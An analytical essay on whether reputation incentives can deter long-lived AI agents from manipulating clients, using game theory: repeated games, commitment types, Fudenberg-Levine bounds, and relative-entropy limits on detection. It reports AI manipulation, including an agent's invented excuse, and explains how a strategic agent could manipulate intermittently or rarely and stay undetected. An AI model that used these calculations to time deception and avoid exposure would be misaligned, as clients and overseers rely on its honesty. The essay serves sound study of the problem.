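# Whether reputation can deter manipulation among long-lived AI agents

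## Manipulation, reputation and the argument that one deters the other

A reputation is what others believe about someone based on past conduct. Economists have long used it to explain why sellers who could cheat their customers mostly do not. A seller who wants to stay in business would lose future sales by cheating, and that loss can outweigh the gain from cheating once. David Hume gave much the same explanation for why self-interested people keep their promises. The argument also applies to AI agents. If an agent deals with other parties for a long time, and would lose more from a reputation for manipulation than it would gain by manipulating them, it has a reason to stay honest that does not depend on having good values.

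AI agents already trade in settings where it could matter whether reputation deters manipulation. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents now book travel, negotiate terms and complete purchases for people, but that it remains unclear how anyone would confirm who is behind them. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let agents running on its model Claude haggle over the belongings of 69 employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking a human to approve any of them.

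Some newer marketplaces add public track records. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) described one in which agents hire one another and build lasting reputations. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a persistent identifier in one registry and collects feedback about it in another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined both registries across three blockchains.

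### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is deliberately steering another's beliefs or choices by misleading or bypassing their judgment, usually covertly. "Usually" allows for tactics like nagging and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative even though the target can see what is going on. No definition is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposals by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion.

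Language models can manipulate people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, some of whom discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model behaved manipulatively when the researchers prompted it to, and it changed what participants believed and did, though some of that change may have come from ordinary persuasion. The researchers distinguish harm in the process, which occurs whenever someone tries to subvert another's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which may not follow. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. Clients who rate an agent by outcomes are therefore not rating its honesty.

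Open persuasion is the form of influence closest to manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as influence by honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about where it ends. A surgeon's choice of words is a hard case, because some evidence suggests that patients agree to an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate. Both figures are true, and the surgeon has to put one of them first. Some framing is therefore unavoidable, but it can still be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a passenger on a packed subway car who cannot help bumping into people, and takes advantage of this to knock a rival for a job out of the door. On the definition above, the surgeon manipulates if the wording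 is meant to get consent without the patient weighing the risk. Another surgeon might say the same sentence because it is easier to understand, and a reader could not tell the two apart from a transcript.

Lying is narrower than manipulation in that it requires a statement. The standard definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes with intent to deceive, though *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers now reject the requirement of intent. An AI adviser might recommend an insurance policy, say only true things about it, and leave out that its operator earns a commission on the sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) holds that nobody can lie by omission, so the adviser has not lied. But the philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberately withholding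 information as deception when it leads the other person to a false conclusion. If the adviser kept quiet so that the client would think the advice was disinterested, it manipulated the client, even though a reviewer who checked every sentence for truth would find nothing wrong.

Breaking a promise is a different wrong from manipulation, since someone can make a promise sincerely and break it later. T. M. Scanlon's "Guilty Secret" case, discussed in the course notes in Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), tests this distinction. A man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him, but he would have acted the same way if you had refused. If you meant the promise and later blurt out the story, you have broken your word without manipulating anyone. If you never meant it, you deliberately gave him a false belief about what you would do, which counts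 as manipulation even though it didn't change what he did.

An agent that makes an honest error can mislead someone without deliberately steering them, but it is hard to say what "deliberately" could mean for software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers a definition of intent that makes no claim about an inner life. Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that maintains its influence over the person.

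*Project Deal* includes a hard case in which an agent, arranging a day out with an employee's dog, falsely excused its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving to a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human on the internet. The excuse may have softened the other side, but nothing suggests that the agent chose it for that effect, so it seems more likely to have been an error. If the agent habitually invented excuses only when they helped close a deal, that would suggest manipulation. Some philosophers would call it manipulation even if someone trying to get their way was merely reckless about how they did it.

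### A seller, its clients and a repeated game

Game theory makes the reputation argument exact. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) introduces the subject with the product-choice game, in which a firm chooses between high and low effort and a customer chooses between a customized and a standardized product. In the version used here, the firm is an AI agent that sells or advises, and it either deals honestly or manipulates. The client either trusts the agent and buys what it recommends, or distrusts it and settles for something safe and standard. They choose without seeing each other's choice. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first, then the client's.

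| | Client trusts | Client distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is honest | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Agent manipulates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the client puts the chance of honesty at *p*. Trusting yields 3*p* on average, and distrusting yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Trusting is at least as good as distrusting when 3*p* is at least 1 + *p*, which means *p* is at least 50%.

The agent earns 3 instead of 2 by manipulating a trusting client, and 1 instead of 0 by manipulating a distrustful one, so in a single dealing it should manipulate regardless of what the client does. A client who can work this out will distrust the agent. Manipulation and distrust form the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both sides get 1, although honesty and trust would have given the agent 2 and the client 3.

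In a repeated game, the players face the same interaction, called the stage game, repeatedly and can react to what happened before. The agent is a long-lived player that stays for the whole game. Its clients are short-lived players who each deal with the agent once and care only about that dealing, but can look up how it treated earlier clients. The agent weighs future payoffs by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so a payoff of 1 is worth δ now if it comes in the next period and δ² if it comes in the period after that. The discount factor can reflect the chance that the game will end, rather than impatience. If there is a one in ten chance that an operator will retire the agent after each period, a perfectly patient agent should still use a δ of 0.9.

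It matters that nobody knows which period will be the last. If everyone knew, the agent would manipulate in that period because it would have no future business to protect, and the client, expecting this, would distrust it. Behavior in the period before would then have no effect on future business either, so the agent would manipulate then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Mailath and Samuelson note that when the product-choice game has a fixed end, the only equilibrium in which all threats are credible is manipulation and distrust in every period. An agent with a published retirement date is in that position, at least if its clients are sure it cares only about its own payoff.

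### What "long-lived" can mean for an AI agent

A human shopkeeper has one memory, one business name and one bank account, and they all last about as long as the shopkeeper does. An AI agent can lose or replace any one of these while keeping the others.

An agent with persistent memory can carry what it learned from one client over to the next. This helps it plan, but it has no reputation to lose unless clients can recognise it too. A persistent account lets them do so, and the ERC-8004 registries are meant to provide one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that agents hold signed digital credentials that prove their track record to new buyers. They also describe identifier schemes that vary widely in permanence, including one that suits disposable agents created for a single task. But Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting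 the Agent* that ERC-8004 gives an agent an identity on the blockchain without tying it to an accountable person or firm, so whoever controls the agent can abandon an account with a bad reputation and open another.

That controller is the principal, the person or organization the agent acts for, and a principal may outlast many agents. The market in *Project Deal* ran for one week, but its participants kept working in the same office afterwards. One of them told Claude that it was important to come across as nice and not as a haggler, because the people on the other side were coworkers. The employee gave the agent these instructions to protect their own reputation. Deterrence of this kind can work even if the agent remembers nothing, but whoever decides how the agent behaves, whether principal or agent, must also bear the later loss.

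### Reputation as punishment and reputation as belief

Game theorists use the word "reputation" for two different mechanisms, and the difference affects how much one should expect from either.

In what Mailath and Samuelson call the interpretive approach to reputation, clients know that the agent cares only about its own payoff. They trust it as long as its record is clean, and distrust it permanently once they learn of a manipulation. While its record is clean, the agent stays honest to keep their trust, so it is sensible to trust it. After a known manipulation, honesty can't win the clients back, so the agent manipulates and it is sensible to distrust it. The approach is called interpretive because "reputation" is only a name for the way the players' strategies fit together.

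The argument's weakness is that the game has other equilibria. In one, clients never trust the agent and it always manipulates. If the agent is patient enough, it can receive any average payoff between 1 and 2 in equilibrium. A good record also isn't evidence in this theory, because the game ahead is the same after a thousand honest dealings as it was on the first day. Clients therefore have no more reason to expect honesty than they had then.

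The other mechanism depends on clients being unsure of the agent's type, the hidden fact about it that determines how it behaves. It may be a strategic type, which does whatever maximizes its own payoff, or a commitment type, which follows a fixed rule such as always being honest, even when breaking the rule would raise its payoff. In the strict sense, the agent's reputation is the probability that clients assign to the commitment type, given the agent's record. Suppose clients think one agent in ten is committed to honesty, and expect a strategic agent to be honest half the time. One honest dealing, seen by everyone, raises the probability of the honest type from 10% to about 18%. One exposed manipulation lowers it to zero, because the committed type never manipulates. A strategic agent therefore has a motive to behave honestly so that clients keep believing it may be the honest type. If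 it is patient enough, even a small initial probability that it is the honest type guarantees it close to the full payoff from being honest and trusted.

The doubt is realistic for AI agents, because a client cannot look inside a seller's model and developers do try to train models that are honest even when honesty is disadvantageous. Whether clients have that doubt about a given agent is an empirical question. Where they do not, deterrence depends entirely on the punishment mechanism.

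### How likely detection has to be

The punishment mechanism yields a simple condition for deterrence if we assume that each act of manipulation is discovered with probability *d* before the next client arrives, that every later client then distrusts the agent for good, and that nobody ever accuses an honest agent. In practice, complaints are less reliable than these assumptions imply.

An agent that enjoys its clients' trust gains 1 by manipulating once, since it earns 3 instead of 2. If the clients find out, it earns 1 instead of 2 in every later period. A loss of 1 in each later period is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The agent suffers that loss with probability *d*, so manipulation does not pay when

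1 ≤ *d* × δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently 1 − δ ≤ δ*d*.

If the manipulation goes unnoticed, the agent's situation is unchanged and it faces the same comparison again. An agent that cannot gain by manipulating once therefore cannot gain by doing so repeatedly.

At δ = 0.9 the later losses total 9, and the condition holds if the probability of detection is at least one ninth, or about 11%. This is encouraging, because honesty would still be worthwhile even if eight manipulations in nine went unnoticed. At δ = 0.99 a detection rate of roughly 1% is enough. At δ = 0.5 detection must be certain, and at lower values even certain detection does not deter manipulation.

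The necessary detection rate depends on how clients respond to manipulation and how much the agent gains from it. If clients forgive after five periods, the later losses at δ = 0.9 shrink from 9 to about 3.7, and the necessary rate rises to 27%. If clients never forgive but manipulation brings in 5 more than honesty instead of 1, the rate is 56%. With a gain of 10, no rate is high enough. Gatta and colleagues also compare the gain with the later losses, for agents that can start again under a new account. They add that a good reputation increases both, because clients entrust more business to a well-regarded agent and so leave it more to steal.

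Detection also depends on clients noticing that something went wrong, and *Project Deal* gives some reason to doubt that they will. In two of its four parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model as their agent. Sellers with the weaker model got less money for the same goods, and buyers with it paid more. But participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.06 for the weaker model and 4.05 for the stronger, on a scale where 4 is even-handed. As far as the account shows, nobody had manipulated them, but clients who don't notice a bad price could well fail to notice manipulation that caused it.

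### The argument in six premises

Put together, the deterrence argument concludes that a long-lived AI agent will refrain from manipulating those it deals with. It rests on these premises:

1. Others think it possible that the agent is honest, and they respond to its record. Clients who are certain that it manipulates will distrust it whatever it does, and clients who never look at the record will trust it whatever it did.

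2. The record reveals manipulation soon enough. Every client the agent reaches before the news does is one it can exploit at no cost to its standing.

3. The record stays with whoever decides how the agent behaves. Depending on the case, that may be the agent itself or its principal.

4. The loss exceeds the gain. In the product-choice game this is the requirement that 1 − δ be at most δ*d*, and larger temptations need better detection or a longer future.

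5. Honesty is the conduct that reputation rewards. An adviser that tells clients what they like to hear might collect better ratings than a candid one.

6. The agent responds to these incentives. It, or the principal who instructs it, has to foresee the loss of trust and act on that, which a payoff table takes for granted and a trained model may or may not do.

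## Commitment types and what they guarantee to a patient agent

The first premise of the deterrence argument is that clients think the agent might be honest. Economists learned how much a slight chance of this kind can matter by studying the chain-store paradox.

### The chain store paradox

A chain store has a branch in each of many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival sees what happened in the earlier towns and decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival enters, the store can either share the market or fight a price war that loses money for both. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) set the store's payoff at 0 if it shares, −1 if it fights, and more than 1 if the rival stays out. The rival gets 0 if it stays out, *b* (between 0 and 1) if it enters and the store shares, and *b* − 1, a loss, if it enters and the store fights.

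In the last town, the store has no later rivals to scare off, so it will share the market and the rival will enter. A price war in the second-to-last town therefore can't deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Trust in an agent with a published retirement date fails in the same way. Yet one would expect the store to fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning", and thought that explaining how people really behave would take a theory of limited rationality.

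Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational but made the rivals slightly unsure whether the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing a market. If the store ever shares a market, it proves that it is weak, and rivals enter every remaining town. A weak store therefore fights early entrants to pass for a strong one. The rivals foresee this and stay away, so the store rarely has to fight.

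Suppose *b* is ½ and rivals initially think there is a 10% chance that the store is strong. In equilibrium, a rival stays out if that chance exceeds *b*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of towns left, including its own. With four towns left the threshold is 6.25%, so the rival stays out. With three left it is 12.5%, so the rival enters, and a weak store fights with probability one third. If the store fights, rivals raise their estimate of the chance that it is strong from 10% to 25%, which leaves the next rival indifferent between entering and staying out. Even if rivals initially think there is only a one in a thousand chance that the store is strong, they stay out until about the last ten towns, however many towns there are.

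Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result with a different source of doubt. The store in their model always loses money by fighting, but rivals allow a small chance that it is a commitment type, which follows a fixed rule such as fighting every entrant. They calculated that if staying out is worth at least three quarters of what unopposed entry would bring each rival, then at most 4 rivals will ever enter against a store that always fights when the initial chance of the rule is one in a thousand, at most 9 when it is one in a million, and at most 14 when it is one in a billion.

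Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that a weak store can deter rivals even when they all know it is weak, provided each is unsure whether the others know. By the same logic, a client who is privately certain that an agent cares only about its own payoff could still trust it if the agent has other clients to impress.

The store earns a reputation for aggression, and the mechanism does not favor good conduct over bad. The early results also depended so heavily on which commitment type the theorist assumed that the theory predicted very little. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that, at least in games between long-lived players, a suitably chosen type can support almost any payoffs better than those of the one-shot equilibrium (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 9*).

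### The Fudenberg–Levine theorem

Suppose an agent could publicly commit to one action, and clients then did whatever was best for them. In the product-choice game, the agent would commit to honesty, because clients would then trust it and it would earn 2. Committing to manipulation would earn it only 1. Game theorists call the payoff from the best such commitment the Stackelberg payoff.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved what is now usually called the Fudenberg–Levine theorem. Suppose the short-lived players give some positive probability, however small, to a type that always takes the Stackelberg action. Then the strategic long-lived player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1. Payoffs are discounted averages, so earning 2 in every period gives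 a payoff of 2.

To prove this for the product-choice game, suppose clients initially give the honest type a 1% probability, and each client sees how the agent treated every earlier client. Now suppose a strategic agent is honest in every period, whatever clients expect of it.

A client distrusts the agent only if it puts the chance of honest conduct, *p*, at 50% or less. This chance includes both the honest type, which always acts honestly, and a strategic agent that happens to behave well. When the agent then acts honestly, Bayes' rule divides the probability that it is the honest type by *p*, which at least doubles that probability if the client distrusted the agent. Honesty toward a client who trusts the agent never lowers the probability, because *p* cannot exceed 1.

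Starting from 1%, the probability can double only six times, to 64%, because a seventh doubling would take it above 100%. At most six clients can therefore distrust an agent that is always honest. In the worst case those six come first, and the agent earns 0 from each of them and 2 from every later client. Its discounted average payoff is then 2δ⁶, or 1.88 at δ = 0.99.

A strategic agent can earn at least 2δ⁶ by being honest in every period. It would switch to honesty from any strategy that earned it less, so it earns at least 2δ⁶ in every equilibrium.

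The guarantee weakens quickly as the agent becomes less patient. At δ = 0.9 it is 1.06, only slightly more than the minimum of 1 that an agent can always get by manipulating everybody. The table gives the guarantee for other starting probabilities.

| Initial probability of the honest type | Most clients who can distrust the agent | Guarantee at δ = 0.9 | Guarantee at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
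| 10% | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 |
| One in a million | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 |

The general formula in Manea's *Reputation* (2016) applies when at most κ clients can fail to respond as they would to a committed agent. The agent is then guaranteed δ^κ times the Stackelberg payoff plus (1 − δ^κ) times the worst payoff the committed action can bring. In the product-choice game, the Stackelberg payoff is 2 and the worst payoff is 0, so the guarantee is 2δ^κ.

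The theorem rules out an equilibrium that the punishment mechanism allowed, in which clients never trust a patient agent and it always manipulates them. Honest acts would surprise clients in that equilibrium. If clients thought the agent might be an honest type, however, they would eventually come to expect honesty if it kept acting honestly. They may also suspect other types, such as an agent committed to manipulating everyone, but the bound depends only on the probability they give to the honest type. The bound assumes that clients see the agent's conduct clearly, and noisy signals slow their learning.

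### Clients who walk away

In the product-choice game, a client who distrusts the agent still deals with it and so finds out how it behaves. Real clients can often refuse to deal, and this can destroy the guarantee. Mailath and Samuelson show this with a purchase game. If the client does not buy, both sides get 0. If it buys from an honest agent, both get 1. If it buys from a manipulative agent, the agent gets 2 and the client loses 1.

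Suppose clients again assign a 1% probability to the honest type and expect a strategic agent to manipulate. Nobody buys, so nobody sees how the agent would have behaved, and the 1% never changes. This is an equilibrium in which the agent earns 0 forever, no matter how patient it is. Levine and Fudenberg had warned that their result needs modifying when the players do not move at the same time, because observers may then be unable to tell different strategies apart.

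An honest agent needs business from people who doubt its honesty, but if they won't hire it, they can't learn that it is honest. It might solve this by working for its first clients for free, at least if later clients believe the reports of that work. A chain store that wants a reputation for toughness doesn't have this problem, because a rival who doubts the store will enter and find out, and one who stays away has done what the store wanted.

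An agent may also run out of time to build a reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) deals with games that the players' actions can end early and permanently, possibly before the agent has convinced those who doubt it. For example, if a guarantee allows for six unprofitable clients, an operator who shuts the agent down after three gets no benefit from it.

### Why the guarantee does not cover conduct

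The theorem guarantees a strategic agent a minimum payoff. As Wolitzky points out, this does not mean that the agent takes the committed action in every period. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2020) studied how often a patient player takes each action in the equilibria of such games.

In the product-choice game, an agent can earn nearly the full payoff from honesty while being honest only about a third of the time. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.99 manipulates its first client, who expected this and distrusted it. Everyone now knows the agent is strategic, but the next client trusts it anyway. From then on, the agent is honest with probability 1/2 toward each client who trusts it. Whenever it manipulates one of them, the next client distrusts it. The agent manipulates that client too, and the client after that trusts it again.

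Neither the agent nor its clients can do better by acting differently. A client who trusts the agent has a 50% chance of being treated honestly, which is just enough to make trust reasonable. The agent earns 3 in one period and 1 in the next if it manipulates a trusting client, and 2 in each period if it is honest with two trusting clients in a row. Discounting makes manipulation slightly more valuable because the 3 comes first, but a 1% chance that distrust lasts for a second period cancels the difference. The agent could have passed for the honest type by treating its first client honestly, but it would have earned 0 instead of 1 in that period and no more than 2 per period afterwards.

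The agent's average payoff is 1.99, above the guaranteed 1.88. Its clients average about 1.33, compared with 3 from an always-honest agent they trust. An equilibrium in which the agent is always honest also exists, but the theorem does not imply that it will be played.

Randomizing can also raise the agent's payoff. Manea shows that a patient agent that never randomizes cannot earn much more than 2, since clients eventually predict what it will do. But clients might also think the agent could be a type that is honest at random two times in three. If they knew they faced this type, they would still trust it, because trusting would bring them 2 on average and distrusting about 1.67. The agent would earn 2⅓, more than it could get from complete honesty. Mailath and Samuelson show that a sufficiently patient agent is guaranteed nearly that much if clients give this type any positive probability.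 It takes more patience because clients need longer to tell an agent that is honest two thirds of the time from one that is honest half the time.

An agent that is always honest may not be honest by disposition. In some equilibria, the strategic type imitates the honest type perfectly. Clients then expect honesty from both types, so honest conduct gives them no evidence of which one they face. If they initially assign the honest type a 1% probability, they still assign it 1% after a thousand honest dealings. As Wolitzky points out, clients become convinced of what the agent will do, but not necessarily that it is committed to doing it.

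That is enough for a client if the agent has as much to lose when they deal as it did before, but not for an operator who plans to move the agent to a job where nobody keeps a record.

### Where a commitment type could come from

Clients have to assign some probability to the agent being a type that stays honest even when honesty costs it money. Such a type makes sense, although game theorists have sometimes called types like it "crazy". Mailath and Samuelson note that a type that always takes the same action can be described as a player with unusual preferences. An always-honest agent gets a payoff of 1 from every honest dealing and 0 from every other, so it prefers to be honest.

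Conditional rules are harder to explain in this way. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, and no preferences over single rounds would directly produce that behavior. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, proved that uncertainty about payoffs can produce this or any other fixed plan when the game has a known end. They replace each commitment type with a "twin" that can choose any action and only wants to maximize the sum of its payoffs, but does not know exactly what they are.

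Weinstein and Yildiz use a repeated prisoner's dilemma as their example. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 6, and the other gets 0. The tit-for-tat player's twin thinks it almost certainly faces an ordinary opponent. But it also thinks its choices appreciably affect its payoff only if it faces one of several very unlikely opponents, so it plans for those. Weinstein and Yildiz design these opponents so that tit-for-tat is the twin's only rational plan. Ordinary players therefore have the same reason to imitate the twin as they would if it followed a fixed rule.

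This works only if the uncertainty about payoffs is wide enough that clients think the agent might prefer honesty. In the product-choice game with a fixed end, if clients are sure that the agent gains by manipulating, and wonder only whether it gains 0.9 or 1.1, then every agent they consider possible will manipulate in the last period, and trust unravels as before.

Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge as another limitation that their twins do not know their own payoffs. That may be less strange for an AI agent whose principal never told it what a sale is worth, but it is unclear whether such an agent would reason its way to a fixed plan.

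The most obvious commitment type in an AI system is a trained disposition. For example, a developer might train a model so thoroughly that it stays honest even when a lie would help it. A model that misleads one client in a hundred still counts as a commitment type, so long as its lapses are random rather than timed to its advantage. But if it lies once the stakes are high enough, it is a strategic type with a strong preference for honesty, and clients are safe with it only while the temptation is too small to make it lie.

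A hard-coded rule comes closer to what the theory describes. An operator could put software around the model that adds a disclosure of the operator's commission to every recommendation, and the model could not remove it however much it stood to gain. But such a rule covers only what a programmer can specify. Disclosing a commission is easy to specify, but a ban on misleading anyone is much harder. The agent would therefore be committed to disclosure but could still manipulate clients in other ways.

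Milgrom and Roberts suggest some reasons why a firm might not do what is most profitable in a given market, and several of them apply to AI. The firm may have bound itself in advance, its decisions may come from a group of people with no single aim, or the market may be only one part of a larger game it is playing. An AI developer that supplies many operators is playing such a larger game. It may keep a sales agent honest even where one operator would profit from manipulation, because it would lose business elsewhere if there were a scandal. That operator's clients would then see an agent that looks committed to honesty, although the developer is acting strategically.

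Clients can therefore reasonably give the honest type some probability, and a small one is enough for the theorem. Lowering that probability from 1% to 0.1% adds only three distrustful clients. But the theorem also assumes that the agent's type never changes, which isn't a safe assumption about software that its developer updates.

### A reputation for keeping one's word

A type that always takes the same action is a poor model of honesty. An honest adviser recommends different products to different clients, and an honest contractor sometimes has to say that a job will be late. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) study a type that is committed to doing what it announced rather than to any particular action.

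In one example, a firm's costs change from one period to the next, and are low 80% of the time. If it delivers high quality to a customer who trusts it, it earns 1 when its costs are low and loses 1 when they are high. Whatever its costs, delivering low quality earns it 2 from a customer who trusts it and 0 from one who doesn't. If the firm could make binding promises, it would promise high quality when costs were low, openly offer low quality when they were high, and earn 0.8 on average. A firm with a reputation for always delivering high quality has to deliver it even at a loss, and in some equilibria it earns an average of only 0.6.

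In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, a firm privately learns its costs and which actions are available in each period, announces what it intends to do, and then acts. Customers see the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in each earlier period. The honest type chooses its announcements with profit in mind but always does what it announced. The opportunistic type has the same payoffs but can break its word.

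A reputation for honesty can be worthless in this model. If the firm can always choose either quality, then in one equilibrium both types announce and deliver low quality in every period. Customers would take any announcement of high quality as a sign that the firm is opportunistic and about to cheat them. An honest firm therefore has no reason to promise high quality, and because it never does, customers never learn that it would have kept its promise. The firm earns 0 however patient it is.

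A little uncertainty about what the firm can do solves the problem. Occasionally, a contractor may be too ill to do good work, or an inspection may make bad work too risky. An honest firm that can only deliver high quality has to announce high quality, so customers can no longer take that announcement as proof of opportunism. Any customer who still doubts the announcement must think it fairly likely that the firm will break its word. If the firm then keeps its word, customers' estimate of the probability that it is honest rises appreciably. As in the Fudenberg–Levine proof, this can happen only a limited number of times.

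Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, in every equilibrium, a patient firm of either type is then guaranteed nearly its Stackelberg payoff, averaged over the circumstances it may face. In the example, suppose there is a 1% chance in each period that only high quality is possible and a 1% chance that only low quality is. A patient enough firm is then guaranteed about 0.78, close to the 0.8 it would get from binding promises.

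One extension of the model fits an AI adviser better, because the announcement describes a product. The seller chooses how much effort to put in, sees the product's quality, and describes it to a client, who decides whether to trust the seller. Later clients learn whether each description was accurate. The guarantee holds if any amount of effort can lead to any level of quality, but can fail if effort determines quality exactly.

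Many of the ways an AI agent could manipulate clients involve announcements, for example about its goods, its intentions or the other offers it has received. In this model, a marketplace would only have to record whether each announcement turned out to be true, without judging whether the client got good value. The result can also hold despite honest accidents, such as a supplier cancelling an order after the agent has promised delivery. For that case, Fudenberg and colleagues assume that accidents are rare and that either type of firm occasionally makes each possible announcement by mistake.

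The opportunistic type can always imitate the honest type, so it gets at least as high a payoff. Here too, the guarantee is about payoffs, not conduct. Keeping one's word is also only part of honesty. The insurance adviser that kept quiet about its operator's commission would have a perfect record in this model, because everything it said was true.

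## How fast a reputation forms and how long it lasts

In the proof of the Fudenberg–Levine theorem, every client sees exactly how the agent treated earlier clients. If clients initially think there is a 1% chance that the agent is the honest type, an agent that is always honest then meets at most six clients who distrust it. Real clients mostly see ratings, refunds and complaints, and honest agents draw complaints too. Suppose 5% of honest dealings and 15% of manipulative ones end in a complaint. One complaint is then weak evidence of manipulation, and a dealing without one is even weaker evidence of honesty, so clients need many dealings to learn whether the agent is honest.

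### Relative entropy

Relative entropy measures how far an observer's expectations are from the truth. If each outcome *x* really has probability *p*(*x*), and the observer gives it probability *q*(*x*), the relative entropy is

*d*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes and the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero if the observer has every probability right, and positive otherwise.

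Suppose a client is sure that an agent always manipulates, but the agent is always honest. The client expects a complaint with probability 15%, while the true probability is 5%. The relative entropy is 0.05 × log(0.05/0.15) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.85), or about 0.051.

This number also measures how fast clients can learn. Mailath and Samuelson explain that it is the average amount by which each observation raises the logarithm of the odds in favor of the truth. When clients compare "always honest" with "always manipulates", each dealing with an honest agent raises the odds of honesty by about 5% on average. Multiplying the odds by 100 takes about 91 dealings.

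### Gossner's bound

In equilibrium, clients may suspect many types of agent, and they expect a strategic agent to change its behavior as its reputation changes. *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) uses relative entropy to account for both.

A client's prediction error can be measured as the relative entropy between the true probabilities of a complaint and the probabilities the client expected. If clients initially give the honest type probability μ, and the agent always acts as that type would, their total expected error is at most −log μ, which is about 4.6 when μ is 1%. This limit holds in every equilibrium, however long the game lasts.

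The proof starts with the clients' forecast of the agent's whole record. This forecast is a weighted average over the types they consider possible, and the honest type has a weight of 1%. Clients therefore give any record at least a hundredth of the probability it would have if the agent were honest. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is at most log 100, or about 4.6, so its average, the relative entropy, is too. By the chain rule, the relative entropy of the whole record equals the sum of the expected errors in the individual dealings, so the clients' expected errors add up to at most about 4.6.

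A client who is certain of facing a constant manipulator makes an error of 0.051, so the bound allows about 91 such clients. But clients in the product-choice game distrust the agent even when they think it is 50% likely to be honest. They then expect complaints 10% of the time, which reduces the error to about 0.017 and raises the bound to 276 clients. The table compares this with clearer signals, again for a 1% initial probability.

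| What later clients see | Error of a client at the 50% threshold | Most distrustful clients, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's conduct itself | 0.693 | 6.6 |
| A signal that is right two times in three | 0.057 | 81 |
| Complaints, at rates of 5% and 15% | 0.017 | 276 |

The first row agrees with the six clients of the earlier proof. In the last row, an honest agent earns 0 from at most 276 clients on average and 2 from the rest, which guarantees it a payoff of at least 2 × (1 − 276 × (1 − δ)). At δ = 0.99 this bound is negative and therefore useless, whereas the guarantee was 1.88 when clients could see conduct clearly. The bound exceeds 1, the payoff from manipulating everybody, only if δ is above about 0.998. If the agent discounts future payoffs only because it may stop operating, it has to expect at least 550 or so more dealings to reach that threshold. That is a lot for a house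 builder but may not be for software that serves thousands of clients.

Noise weakens the punishment mechanism even more. In that mechanism, clients know that the agent is strategic and distrust it after bad signals. The agent gains 1 by manipulating a trusting client, which raises the chance of a complaint by ten percentage points, so each complaint must reduce its later payoffs by 10 to deter it. But the agent draws complaints in 5% of its dealings even when it is honest, so it loses 0.5 per dealing on average. The formula in *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) therefore limits its payoff to at most 1.5, however patient it is. If the signal is right only two times in three, the limit falls to 1 and the agent manipulates in every period. In both cases, a sufficiently patient agent is guaranteed nearly 2 if clients think it might be the honest type.

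### Why rare manipulation is hard to detect

An agent that manipulates one client in ten, chosen at random, draws complaints in 6% of its dealings. An honest agent draws them in 5%, and the relative entropy between the two rates is only 0.00094. Clients who expect the 6% rate from an agent that is in fact honest could go on expecting it for about 4,900 dealings before their errors added up to 4.6. Clients therefore need 54 times as many dealings to tell this agent from an honest one as they would for an agent that manipulates every client.

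This happens because, when two rates are close, relative entropy shrinks roughly with the square of the difference between them. Over 1,000 dealings, an honest agent receives 50 complaints on average, and chance variation is typically about 7 in either direction. A constant manipulator receives around 150, too many to attribute to chance. An agent that manipulates a tenth of its clients receives around 60, and a somewhat unlucky honest agent could easily receive as many.

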